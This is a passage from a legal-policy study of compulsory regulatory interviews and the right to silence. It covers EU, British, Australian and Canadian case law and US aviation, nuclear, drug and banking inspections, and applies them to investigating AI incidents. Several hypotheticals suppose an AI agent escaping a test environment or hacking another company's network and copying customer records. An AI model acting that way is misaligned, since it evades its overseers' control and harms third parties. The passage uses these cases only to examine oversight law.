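If a demand falls within the privilege, the Court does not automatically find the trial unfair. It considers how severe the pressure was, what safeguards the suspect had and how the authorities used the evidence. It has also accepted limited demands for a simple fact. *Recent Developments Concerning the Right to Silence and Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (de Vries, 2022) describes such demands as normally compatible with the privilege, although they can become a problem if prosecutors use the answer against the suspect.

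The right to silence also does not protect false statements. In *Allen v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the Court rejected a complaint from a taxpayer prosecuted for making a false declaration of his assets. It observed that tax systems could hardly work if people did not have to disclose their income. A government could make the same argument for requiring individual AI developers to report incidents truthfully, though the developers could still object to giving details that might help convict them.

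### DB v. Consob

By 2012, two lines of cases appeared to conflict on whether a person suspected of a financial offence had a right to silence. The Court of Justice had required companies to answer factual questions, while the European Court of Human Rights had protected individuals who refused to. In a case from Italy, the Court of Justice had to decide which rule applied to an individual under EU law.

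In May 2012 Consob, the Italian financial markets regulator, fined a man known as DB a total of €300,000 for dealing on inside information and disclosing it unlawfully. It also suspended his status as a "fit and proper" person for 18 months and ordered assets to be confiscated. It fined him another €50,000 for failing to cooperate. He had repeatedly asked to postpone his hearing, and when he attended he refused to answer questions.

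EU law on market abuse told member states to penalize people who did not cooperate with an investigation, and it made no express exception for suspects. Italy's Constitutional Court thought that punishing suspects for staying silent might violate their rights. It asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed a country not to penalize people for refusing to answer when their answers might expose them to a punitive fine. If not, it asked whether the law was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Italian court made clear which answers it expected, and Lonardo (2021), in *The Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court*, describes this as advising the Court of Justice rather than asking for its advice.

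The Italian government defended the fine, pointing out that the legislation let regulators question "any person" and arguing that the *Orkem* rule should apply to individuals as well. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, rejected both arguments in his opinion in *Consob* (2020). He noted that "any person" described whom a regulator could question, not whom it had to punish.

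In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with DB that people under investigation can stay silent if their answers might make them liable for a criminal offence or for an administrative penalty of a criminal nature. They do not have to answer even purely factual questions if prosecutors could later use the facts against them. The Court followed the Strasbourg cases because the Charter has to give at least as much protection as the Convention. It read the market-abuse legislation as allowing countries to respect this right, and said they must.

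The right to silence does not excuse a suspect who refuses to attend a hearing or uses delaying tactics. A regulator could penalize that conduct, but not a suspect's refusal to give incriminating answers once there. An engineer summoned by a European regulator should therefore attend the interview and claim the right there, as in America.

The Court explained only briefly why *Orkem* did not apply. It said those cases concerned penalties on businesses and could not determine how far an individual's right to silence extends. Pikamäe gave a fuller reason. He thought the right mainly protects a person's freedom to decide whether to speak, which the state should not override by coercion.

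### When a fine counts as criminal

DB's right to silence depended partly on whether Consob's fines were criminal in nature. The Court of Justice relied on the Engel criteria, under which the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can make a fine criminal however national law classifies it. The Court left the final decision to the Italian courts but strongly suggested that the fines were criminal. Italian law classified them as administrative, but they could reach €3 million, and Consob could raise them to three times that amount or up to ten times the profit from the offence if the normal maximum seemed too low. The European Court of Human Rights had already treated Consob's penalties as criminal in *Grande Stevens v. Italy* (2014).

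As a compromise, the Commission suggested that people facing administrative fines could have a weaker right to silence, like the one companies have. It relied on *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), a tax surcharge case in which the European Court of Human Rights had said that fair-trial rights need not apply in full outside the "hard core" of criminal law. Pikamäe disagreed, because the court had placed Consob's fines within the hard core and because the right to silence is central to a fair trial. Lonardo agrees with Pikamäe and reads *Jussila* as allowing other safeguards to replace a missing one, not as allowing governments to weaken the right. *De Legé* gives this view some support, because the court repeated the *Jussila* principle but then decided the case under its ordinary rules on self-incrimination.

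### Answers that reach a prosecutor

Even if Consob's fines had not been criminal, DB might still have had a right to silence because, as the Court of Justice observed, Italian prosecutors could use evidence from Consob's investigation in a criminal case against him. The European Court of Human Rights had dealt with a similar problem in *Marttinen v. Finland* (2009), where the authorities fined a debtor for refusing to list his assets in civil debt proceedings while he was under criminal investigation for debt fraud involving the same assets. That court held that the fine violated his right to a fair trial.

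De Vries describes two ways for governments to avoid this problem. Officials can tell a person that she need not incriminate herself and stop pressing her if she objects. Or they can make her answer, and a court can later bar the authorities from using her statement to punish her. The second approach resembles direct-use immunity in American law. It gets information to the regulator sooner, but an engineer who is made to answer has to trust that a court will protect her later.

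The AI Act's fines fall on the company that provides a model, so an engineer at that company may have little to fear from the Commission. But a national prosecutor might charge her with a computer crime. If the prosecutor could use her answers to the Commission, she would have a strong argument for staying silent under *DB v Consob*.

Her employer would still have to answer factual questions under *Orkem*. The Court of Justice did not decide in *DB v Consob* what should happen if she is the only person who knows the facts. The American solution in *Kordel*, where the company has to find someone else to gather the information and answer on its behalf, would be consistent with both her right to silence and the company's duty to answer.

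### Whether companies deserve more protection

Companies have argued for decades that the *Orkem* rule gives them too little protection. Mannesmannröhren-Werke pointed out that Article 6 of the Convention protects "everyone". It added that the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints before they reached the Strasbourg court, had treated a competition fine on a company as a criminal matter. The company argued that, like Funke, it should be able to refuse to help build a case against itself. The Court of First Instance replied that it could not apply the Convention directly and that EU law already offered equivalent protection.

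The first half of that reply is now much weaker, because EU courts have to interpret the Charter consistently with the Convention. The companies' best argument is that the privilege exists partly to ensure a fair trial, in which the authorities prove their case without evidence obtained by coercion. Companies also have a right to a fair trial, and a large fine can do them serious harm.

Regulators can reply that the privilege also protects human dignity and autonomy, which a company does not have. Lonardo traces this argument to a dissenting opinion in *Saunders*, so it has less authority than its supporters suggest. But the majority also stressed respect for the suspect's will to remain silent, which is easier to apply to a person than to a company. The practical argument is stronger. In the steel-tube case, the Commission told the court that it could not enforce competition law if companies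 did not have to help establish the facts. Much the same is true of AI, where the developer holds most of the evidence about what its model did.

The regulators seem to have the better case on factual questions. The right to silence exists partly to prevent false confessions under pressure, and that danger is small when a company's lawyers have weeks to check a date or a list of names. *Orkem* already protects companies against the most unfair questions, although courts could apply it more strictly than they did in *Buzzi Unicem*.

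The Court of Justice had reaffirmed the *Orkem* rule in *Qualcomm* five days before it decided *DB v Consob*. Pereira de Sousa doubts that the later judgment left any room to revisit the rule. According to de Vries, the European Court of Human Rights had never ruled on a company's right to silence as of 2022. He thinks both courts could plausibly accept the *Orkem* rule for companies in general. He notes that when the Strasbourg court considered whether the proceedings in *Sa-Capital Oy v. Finland* (2019) had been fair, it took into account that competition fines usually fall on companies.

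Neither court has clearly decided how the right to silence applies to a person who is also a business. EU competition law applies to any "undertaking", which can include someone who works alone without a company. Under *Orkem* that person would have to answer factual questions, but under *DB v Consob* she could stay silent if her answers might expose her to a punitive fine. An independent developer who releases an AI model in her own name could face the same uncertainty. Pereira de Sousa sees no justification for giving such a person less protection than other individuals, and the reasons for treating companies differently do not seem to apply to her.

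## Compulsory interviews in Britain, Australia and Canada

British, Australian and Canadian statutes often take away a witness's right to refuse to answer a regulator's questions, with a fine or prison for refusing, and in exchange restrict how prosecutors can use her answers. American agencies can offer similar protection by granting immunity to one witness at a time, but in these countries it usually applies to every interview from the start. The three countries differ most over whether prosecutors may use evidence that investigators found by following up a witness's answers.

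### Britain's financial regulators

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is the main British example. Under section 165, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, can send a firm it licenses a written demand for information or documents that it reasonably needs for its work. The regulator does not have to suspect the firm of anything.

Section 166 lets a regulator obtain a report from a skilled person, an outside expert such as an accountant or a security consultant. The Act originally let the regulator order a firm to supply a report on any matter about which the regulator could demand information under section 165. Parliament later let the regulator appoint the expert itself. If the firm appoints the expert, the regulator must still nominate or approve them. The firm pays, and regulators use the power regularly, according to LexisNexis'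 *Reports by skilled persons*. The FCA warns that even a report meant only to diagnose a firm's weaknesses can lead to a formal investigation or enforcement action.

A similar power over AI would let a regulator order a developer to pay for a security expert's report on why an agent escaped from a test environment. The regulator would get expertise it might lack, and the developer could not choose a friendly auditor.

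A financial regulator must appoint an investigator before it can compel an interview. In a general inquiry into a firm, section 171 lets the investigator question the firm and people connected with it, including employees. In some cases, section 172 lets the investigator also question outsiders if this is necessary or expedient. For suspected insider dealing, market manipulation and certain other offences, section 173 lets the investigator question anyone who may have relevant information.

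Under section 177, a court can punish a person who refuses without a reasonable excuse as if she were in contempt, which can mean up to two years in prison. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is a separate offence. Fear of incriminating herself is not a reasonable excuse, because Parliament addressed that concern in section 174.

Section 174 reflects the *Saunders* judgment. If prosecutors later charge the witness, they cannot introduce her compelled statement or ask about it unless she raises it first. They can still use it to prove she lied. The same restriction applies if the regulator tries to fine her for insider dealing or market manipulation, which European judges treat as criminal matters. She doesn't have to claim this protection during the interview.

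But the protection has gaps. The regulator can use her statement in other proceedings, for example to ban her from working in finance, and a prosecutor can use it against her colleagues. Section 174 also does not mention evidence found by following up the statement. If an engineer's answer leads investigators to an incriminating email, British prosecutors can use the email unless the trial judge excludes it as unfair. The interviews in *Allen* fell short of the American standard for this reason.

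Section 174 also covers only statements made to an appointed investigator, so it does not cover what employees tell a skilled person, even though the firm and its contractors must help with that person's report. An employee who speaks frankly to a skilled person may therefore have less protection than one the regulator interviews under threat of prison. If Parliament used skilled persons to examine AI developers, it would need to extend the restriction to statements that the developers' staff made to them.

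Britain also gives suspects no right to silence like the one in *DB v Consob*. The Court of Justice decided that case a month after Britain left the EU's legal system, so British courts can consider it but do not have to follow it.

Companies can claim the privilege in English law, unlike in America, but a statute can override it. In *R v Hertfordshire County Council, ex parte Green Environmental Industries* (2000), a council had found clinical waste on unlicensed sites and asked the company responsible for details, such as who had supplied it. The company asked for an assurance that the council would not use its answers in a prosecution, and the council refused. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the company had to answer anyway, because the council had asked for facts rather than admissions and a trial judge could decide later whether using the answers would be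 unfair. A British AI regulator could probably demand a factual account of an incident from a developer on the same basis, even under a statute with no equivalent of section 174.

### Online safety and data protection

Parliament has since given similar powers to two regulators that deal with technology companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order social media and search companies to supply information, including information they must generate for the purpose. With at least seven days' notice, Ofcom can also make a company let Ofcom staff watch remotely as an algorithm runs or a test takes place, which is close to the power an AI regulator would want. A company commits an offence if it ignores a demand for information, or sends encrypted data so that Ofcom cannot read it.

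The Act also adopts the skilled-person model, and it explicitly requires a company's current and former staff to help the skilled person. During an investigation, Ofcom can summon current and former staff and require them to answer questions. The Act restricts the use of their answers in a later prosecution.

These powers apply only partly to AI developers. Ofcom can demand information from anyone who seems to have what it needs for its online safety work, which could include a developer whose model runs inside a social network. But only the company providing the online service commits an offence by ignoring the demand. Ofcom can summon the developer's engineers for an interview only if the developer itself provides the service under investigation.

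Britain's information regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, gained its own interview power on February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. If it suspects that an organization has broken data protection law, it can summon anyone who has ever worked there. The person can appeal, which normally postpones the interview, but in urgent cases the regulator can require her to attend after 24 hours. If she refuses to answer, it can fine her up to £17.5 million, although any fine must be proportionate.

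The regulator can now also make an organization commission and pay for a report, according to the government's *Data Use and Access Act factsheet*. The law firm Kingsley Napley compares this power to the FCA's skilled-person reviews.

The interview rules only partly follow the financial model. A witness may refuse to answer if her answer would reveal evidence of an offence and expose her to prosecution for it, but she must answer if the offence is under the Data Protection Act itself. Prosecutors can then use her statement to prove that offence only if she contradicts it in court and her own side brings it up. This gives her more protection than section 174, under which prosecutors can use the statement once her side brings it up, even if she hasn't contradicted it.

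After an AI incident, the two rules could apply to the same question. Suppose an agent broke into another company's network and copied its customers' records, and the regulator asks an engineer whether she knew what the agent was doing. Her answer might expose her to prosecution for hacking, so she can refuse. If she answers anyway, the Act protects her only in a prosecution for a data protection offence, and prosecutors might use her words to prove the hacking. She therefore needs a lawyer to tell her which offence each answer might reveal.

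In August 2026, the regulator said it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the recent hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. It did not announce any compulsory interviews.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has none of these powers. As of December 2026, no British statute lets it demand a model, a document or an interview. It depends on developers' goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

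That goodwill may not be enough. In September 2026 AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to its model Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

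The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to require independent checks of safety claims and to stop dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. When the government responded to a different committee, on human rights, in November, it did not commit to an AI bill or to giving AISI a basis in statute, according to the Society's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

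The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues that Britain could lose access to American and Chinese models if it forces developers to accept testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He has a point about models held abroad, since a British order would have been hard to enforce against Anthropic in September if the American government objected. His argument is weaker for records and interviews in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices.

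A narrower power may come from a clause on AI that the government added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of such an incident, the minister said he might have to write to her. The bill was still upcoming on December 1, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

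### Examinations in Australia

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates companies and financial markets. Under section 19 of the ASIC Act 2001, it can summon anyone it reasonably believes has information relevant to an investigation and examine that person on oath. The examination takes place in private, and the witness can bring a lawyer. A witness who refuses to answer can be imprisoned for up to two years. ASIC does not regulate AI safety, but it could use this power if a developer listed in Australia had misled investors about an incident.

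Under section 68, fear of self-incrimination is not a reasonable excuse for refusing to answer. But before answering, the witness can claim that the answer might incriminate her or expose her to a penalty. If that is true, nobody can use the answer against her in a criminal trial or penalty proceedings, except to prove that she lied. Lawyers therefore tell witnesses to say "privilege" before each risky answer. An engineer who forgets loses the protection for that answer, whereas in Britain section 174 applies automatically.

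Even if an interviewee claims the privilege, Australian prosecutors can use evidence derived from her answers. For a few years after 1989 they could not, but the regulator complained that it could not prosecute company fraud effectively if it had to prove that each piece of evidence was untainted. Parliament removed derivative-use immunity in 1992. The witnesses in *Kastigar* had also worried about tracing evidence, but Parliament resolved the problem in the regulator's favor.

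Companies in Australia have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Environment Protection Authority v Caltex Refining Co Pty Ltd* (1993), a state environmental agency had charged an oil company with polluting the sea and demanded its documents. The High Court, Australia's highest court, ruled against the company by four votes to three. The judges divided over much the same arguments about human dignity, enforcement and fair trials that companies and regulators have made in Europe. In the Evidence Act 1995, Parliament abolished the privilege for companies in federal courts.

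Australian courts have been more protective of individuals already charged with a crime. In *X7 v Australian Crime Commission* (2013), the Commission had summoned a man awaiting trial for drug offences and questioned him about the same events, but had forbidden anyone to give his answers to the prosecutors. The High Court held, by three votes to two, that the Commission had no power to question him about those events. Once he had given his account on oath, he could no longer base his defence solely on the weaknesses in the prosecution's case. The majority said that Parliament would have to authorize such questioning clearly, and in 2015 it did so for the Commission.

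A few months after *X7*, the High Court allowed an examination in *Lee v New South Wales Crime Commission* (2013), by four votes to three. The Commission was trying to confiscate the assets of people already facing criminal charges. The majority concluded that the legislature had expected confiscation cases and prosecutions to overlap, and noted that a court would supervise the questioning. The two cases are difficult to reconcile, and the outcomes partly depended on which judges heard them. The main lesson for drafters is to state explicitly whether a regulator may examine someone who has been charged.

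In *Lee v The Queen* (2014), the Crime Commission had questioned two suspects in secret before they were charged. It then gave the transcripts to prosecutors, although the statute required it to keep them from anyone whose access might make a trial unfair. The High Court unanimously ordered new trials, without requiring the defendants to show that the prosecutors had gained a particular advantage from the transcripts.

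The Court went further in *Strickland v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions* (2018). Company employees suspected of foreign bribery had declined to talk to police, so the Australian Crime Commission questioned them while police officers secretly watched from another room. The Court permanently stopped the prosecutions. A court could do the same if an AI regulator questioned an engineer on behalf of the police.

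### Immunity in Canada

Canada gives witnesses more protection than Britain or Australia. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the main rules in *British Columbia Securities Commission v Branch* (1995). Two officers of a company under investigation refused the Commission's summons to testify and bring records. The Court held that they had to comply, but that prosecutors could not later use their testimony against them. The protection also covers evidence that the authorities would not have found without the testimony.

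The witness first has to show a plausible connection between her testimony and the evidence. Prosecutors must then prove that they would probably have found the evidence anyway. They could use the engineer's email, for example, if investigators had arranged to copy the mailbox before she testified. American law is stricter on prosecutors, because under *Kastigar* a hypothetical source is not enough.

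A Canadian witness can also refuse to testify if the main purpose of calling her is to get evidence for prosecuting her. In *Branch* the Court found that the Commission was trying to protect investors, a legitimate purpose. Existing business records receive much less protection than testimony because nobody forced the officers to create them.

The Supreme Court of Canada treats reports required by a regulatory law differently. In *R v Fitzpatrick* (1995), the captain of a fishing boat in British Columbia had radioed in his estimated catch and kept daily logs, as the law required. The government used both to prosecute him for exceeding his quota. The Court allowed this because he had chosen to enter a licensed industry and because the government needed the reports from every boat to conserve fish. The ruling resembles the American required-records rule, although the captain's reports were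 new statements rather than existing files.

The Court reached the opposite result in *R v White* (1999). A driver had told the police about a fatal collision because the law required drivers to report accidents. The Court held that prosecutors could not use her report to convict her of leaving the scene. She was speaking to a police officer who was already investigating her, and driving is too ordinary to count as joining a regulated industry.

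If an individual AI developer needed a license to train large models and the regulator prosecuted her for breaking its safety rules, the regulator could probably use her incident report against her under *Fitzpatrick*. If the police used the same report to charge her with hacking, she could rely on *White* to keep it out of evidence.

### When an audit becomes a criminal investigation

In *R v Jarvis* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide when tax officials should have stopped using their power to make Jarvis cooperate. Any AI regulator with auditors would face the same problem. An informant had told the tax authorities that Jarvis had not declared income from selling his late wife's art. An auditor questioned him and examined his records, then referred the case to criminal investigators.

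The Court held that this power ends once the predominant purpose of an inquiry is to establish whether someone is criminally liable. From then on, investigators need a warrant and the suspect can stay silent. Grounds to suspect a crime do not by themselves change the purpose, since auditors often need to ask about suspicious things they find.

To identify the purpose, judges consider whether officials had enough evidence to bring charges, whether they were acting as if they had begun a criminal investigation, and whether the auditor had sent her files to the investigators or was collecting evidence for them. They also consider what the information is relevant to. How much a taxpayer earned is relevant to his tax bill, but whether he hid it deliberately may be relevant only to his guilt. No single factor is decisive. The Court found that the auditor was still conducting an audit when she met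 Jarvis.

Suppose an AI safety agency asks a developer's engineer how an AI agent escaped and whether it could happen again. Those questions serve an audit even if the agency suspects a crime. The purpose of the questioning has probably changed if the agency has already given its files to the police and an officer then asks the auditor to find out whether the engineer deliberately let the agent escape. The agency may continue a separate safety audit of the model, but it cannot give criminal investigators the answers it compels after that point.

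The *Jarvis* rule does not cover information that auditors properly obtained while they were still auditing. The Court let criminal investigators use that information and did not apply the derivative-use protection from *Branch*. An engineer therefore has reason to be careful even in a routine audit. The protection also may not help her against an administrative fine. In *Guindon v Canada* (2015), the Court held that a penalty of more than C$500,000 on a lawyer for false tax documents was not criminal, so the rights of a person charged with an offence did not apply.

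A Canadian company has no privilege against self-incrimination of its own. In *R v Amway Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a company cannot claim an accused person's right not to testify, because a company cannot be a witness.

The table below compares the main examination powers. For Britain it describes the financial statute, and for Australia ASIC's examinations.

| | Britain | Australia | Canada |
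|---|---|---|---|
| Must the person answer? | Yes | Yes, but *X7* may prevent questions about a pending charge | Yes, unless the main purpose is to incriminate her |
| May prosecutors use the answer against her? | No, unless she raises it at trial or they accuse her of lying | No, if she claimed the privilege first, except to prove she lied | Generally no for testimony, except to prove she lied; often yes for required reports and routine audits |
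| May they use evidence found through the answer? | Yes, unless a judge excludes it as unfair | Yes, in general | For testimony, only if they would have found it anyway |
| Does a company have the privilege? | Yes, but statutes can override it | No | No |

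## How aviation, nuclear power, medicines and banking are examined

American inspectors work inside nuclear plants and the largest banks every day, and they can enter a drug factory without suspecting its owner of wrongdoing. Over decades, and usually after disasters, these industries and aviation have developed different rules on what a company must open to inspection, what happens if it refuses, and whether anyone can use its employees' statements against them.

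### Aviation

In 1935 an airliner crash killed Bronson Cutting, a US senator, and Congress responded with an air safety law in 1938. Accident investigation later passed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which finds causes but cannot fine an airline or ground a pilot. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, likewise provides that the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to apportion blame. It also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless an authority decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

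The National Transportation Safety Board can enter an accident site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses, and a court can enforce its subpoenas. A mechanic who fears prosecution can claim the privilege against self-incrimination, since the Board's inquiry gives her no automatic immunity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the certificate of an airline that withholds required records. Since 2012, the FAA has generally had to tell a pilot it is investigating that she need not respond and that it may use any response as evidence.

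Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. This lets a manufacturer's engineers help investigators without the resulting report being used against their employer in such a lawsuit. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the court excluded both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. But the Board's regulations let litigants use the separate factual reports that its investigators write, so the statute mainly keeps out the Board's conclusions. The statute also does not mention criminal cases.

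Another crash led to protection for people who report problems before anyone is hurt. In December 1974 a Boeing 727 approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing the same way weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but according to NASA there was then no accepted way to warn everyone else quickly.

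The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to an agency that could ground them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no enforcement power, to receive the reports and remove the names, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

Under one of the two protections set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, to penalize anyone. This resembles derivative-use immunity, except that it does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names still attached.

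The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation some other way. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and radar records it. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days. She must also have acted inadvertently, have no violation on record from the previous five years, and not have shown that she is unfit to fly. NASA sends her a stamped slip as proof that she filed the report, and it keeps no copy of the slip.

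### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Its predecessor tested the idea in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, and the NRC assigned its first twenty permanent inspectors in 1978. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the program, and by 1981 every operating plant had an inspector.

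These resident inspectors read control-room logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety concerns from workers. To keep them independent, the NRC discourages them from socializing with plant staff and moves them after seven years at most.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspections* (2014) requires a nuclear plant to give NRC inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC treats holding an inspector at the gate for longer than regular employees as a violation. A plant that refuses access risks a fine or losing its license.

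A second rule requires any information that a company gives the NRC about a plant to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The company must also report information with significant implications for public safety within two working days. But, according to FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (2025), a company violates this reporting duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant. That is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it also rewards one that avoids looking into possible problems. A similar rule for AI developers should cover risks they ought to have recognized.

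The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows why inspectors need truthful answers as well as access. In 2001 the NRC wanted plants of its type to check for cracks around the lid of the reactor vessel. Davis-Besse's staff assured the agency that past inspections had been good enough for the plant to keep running until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking coolant had corroded a large hole in the lid. An NRC official said the agency would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known of the leak, according to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*.

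The operator agreed to pay more than $23 million in fines, and the NRC banned several employees from the industry for one to five years. Juries convicted two of them of making false statements. One, the engineering manager David Geisen, received four months of home confinement and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice. Geisen and his colleagues had no special immunity for what they told the NRC, and such immunity would not have covered lies.

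In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation to justify the cut, and the NRC is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee who said inspectors had found problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the agency, pointed to the self-inspections that overlooked safety problems before the Fukushima disaster. An AI regulator would find it harder to justify fewer inspections by past safety, because a frontier developer may replace its best model within months, while the NRC has a long record of similar reactors.

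### Medicines

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required them to report harmful reactions (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*).

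One section of the 1938 law let inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enter factories with the owner's permission, but another made it a crime to refuse. When the president of an apple-processing company refused them entry, the Supreme Court ruled his conviction invalid in *United States v. Cardiff* (1952) because the law did not give fair warning of what was criminal. Congress removed the need for permission in 1953.

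Under section 704 of the current law, an inspector may enter at a reasonable time after showing her credentials and giving written notice. In a prescription-drug factory she can examine records, processes and equipment, but not financial data, most sales data or some research data. Refusing her entry is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Since 2012 the law has also treated drugs as adulterated if their manufacturer delays, denies or limits a factory inspection. The manufacturer then cannot lawfully sell them, which for most companies is a more serious threat than a fine.

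Section 704 does not expressly require employees to answer questions, and it gives no immunity for what they say or for the records they produce. Congress did provide such protection in section 703, which bars prosecutors from using shipping records against the person who supplied them on request. Under the FDA's rules, a company's report of a harmful reaction is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, but the report can still be used as evidence.

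Executives have particular reason to be careful about what they say because of *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found rodents again on a later visit. Park said he had relied on dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

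The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. It held that prosecutors only had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about it or took part in it. An executive can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent the violation. The dissenters thought the judge's instructions had let the jury convict Park simply for holding his job.

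Applied to AI, the *Park* rule would give chief executives a strong reason to learn what their safety staff know. It would also make it easier for an executive to claim the privilege when an inspector asked whether she had authority over a model's safeguards, because her answer might supply part of the case against her. A legislature that adopted the rule would therefore need to get evidence of who was responsible from the company's records.

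### Banking

Federal examiners have had the power to question bank officers under oath since the 1860s. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and the government then began insuring deposits, which gave it a direct financial interest in finding weak banks early. After hundreds of savings institutions collapsed in the 1980s, Congress required a full examination at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller, healthy banks. The largest banks have examiners on site all year.

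Bank examiners can see loan files, internal reports and computer systems. A bank that refuses them access can be fined and can lose its deposit insurance, and a person who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. An employee can claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but if she answers, she has no general immunity, unlike witnesses under the British financial statute.

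Confidentiality makes this arrangement easier for banks to accept. An examiner's report and rating belong to the regulator, and the bank may not publish them without permission. Regulators can also often withhold their opinions and recommendations from people suing the bank. A federal appeals court explained in 1992 that supervision depends on informal, nearly continuous communication, which fear of disclosure would discourage. This protection does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for good cause.

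Congress added another protection in 2006. A bank that gives privileged legal papers to its regulator can still withhold them from everyone else. Normally, a company that shows such papers to one outsider can no longer withhold them from others. The telephone company Qwest gave more than 220,000 pages of privileged material to federal investigators, who had agreed to keep it confidential, and an appeals court ruled in 2006 that shareholders suing Qwest could have the documents too. Banks and regulators disagree about whether a regulator can demand a bank's privileged papers, and the law does not settle the question.

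An AI developer has no such protection. If it gave a regulator its lawyers' report on an escaped agent, the companies the agent had hacked could probably obtain the report for their lawsuits. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected an exception like the banks'. Congress could extend the banking rule to AI with little harm, since the victims could still get the underlying facts.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether the examiners are doing their job. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Its depositors had not known about these warnings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had not acted forcefully enough.

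### Whether protection produces more and better reports

Reports to NASA's system rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, put the total number of reports at more than two million. These figures suggest that pilots trust the system, but there was no comparison group and air traffic also grew. A pilot who fears suspension has a reason to file even if nobody learns anything from her report.

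In 2001 Denmark began protecting air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes. They filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to an aviation industry group's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The same reform also penalized failure to report, so the protection may not be the only cause of the increase.

In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order the reports' disclosure. This suggests that the risk of disclosure deters reporting, though people do not always do what they say in surveys. A railroad version of the aviation system, also run by NASA, protected workers, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined.

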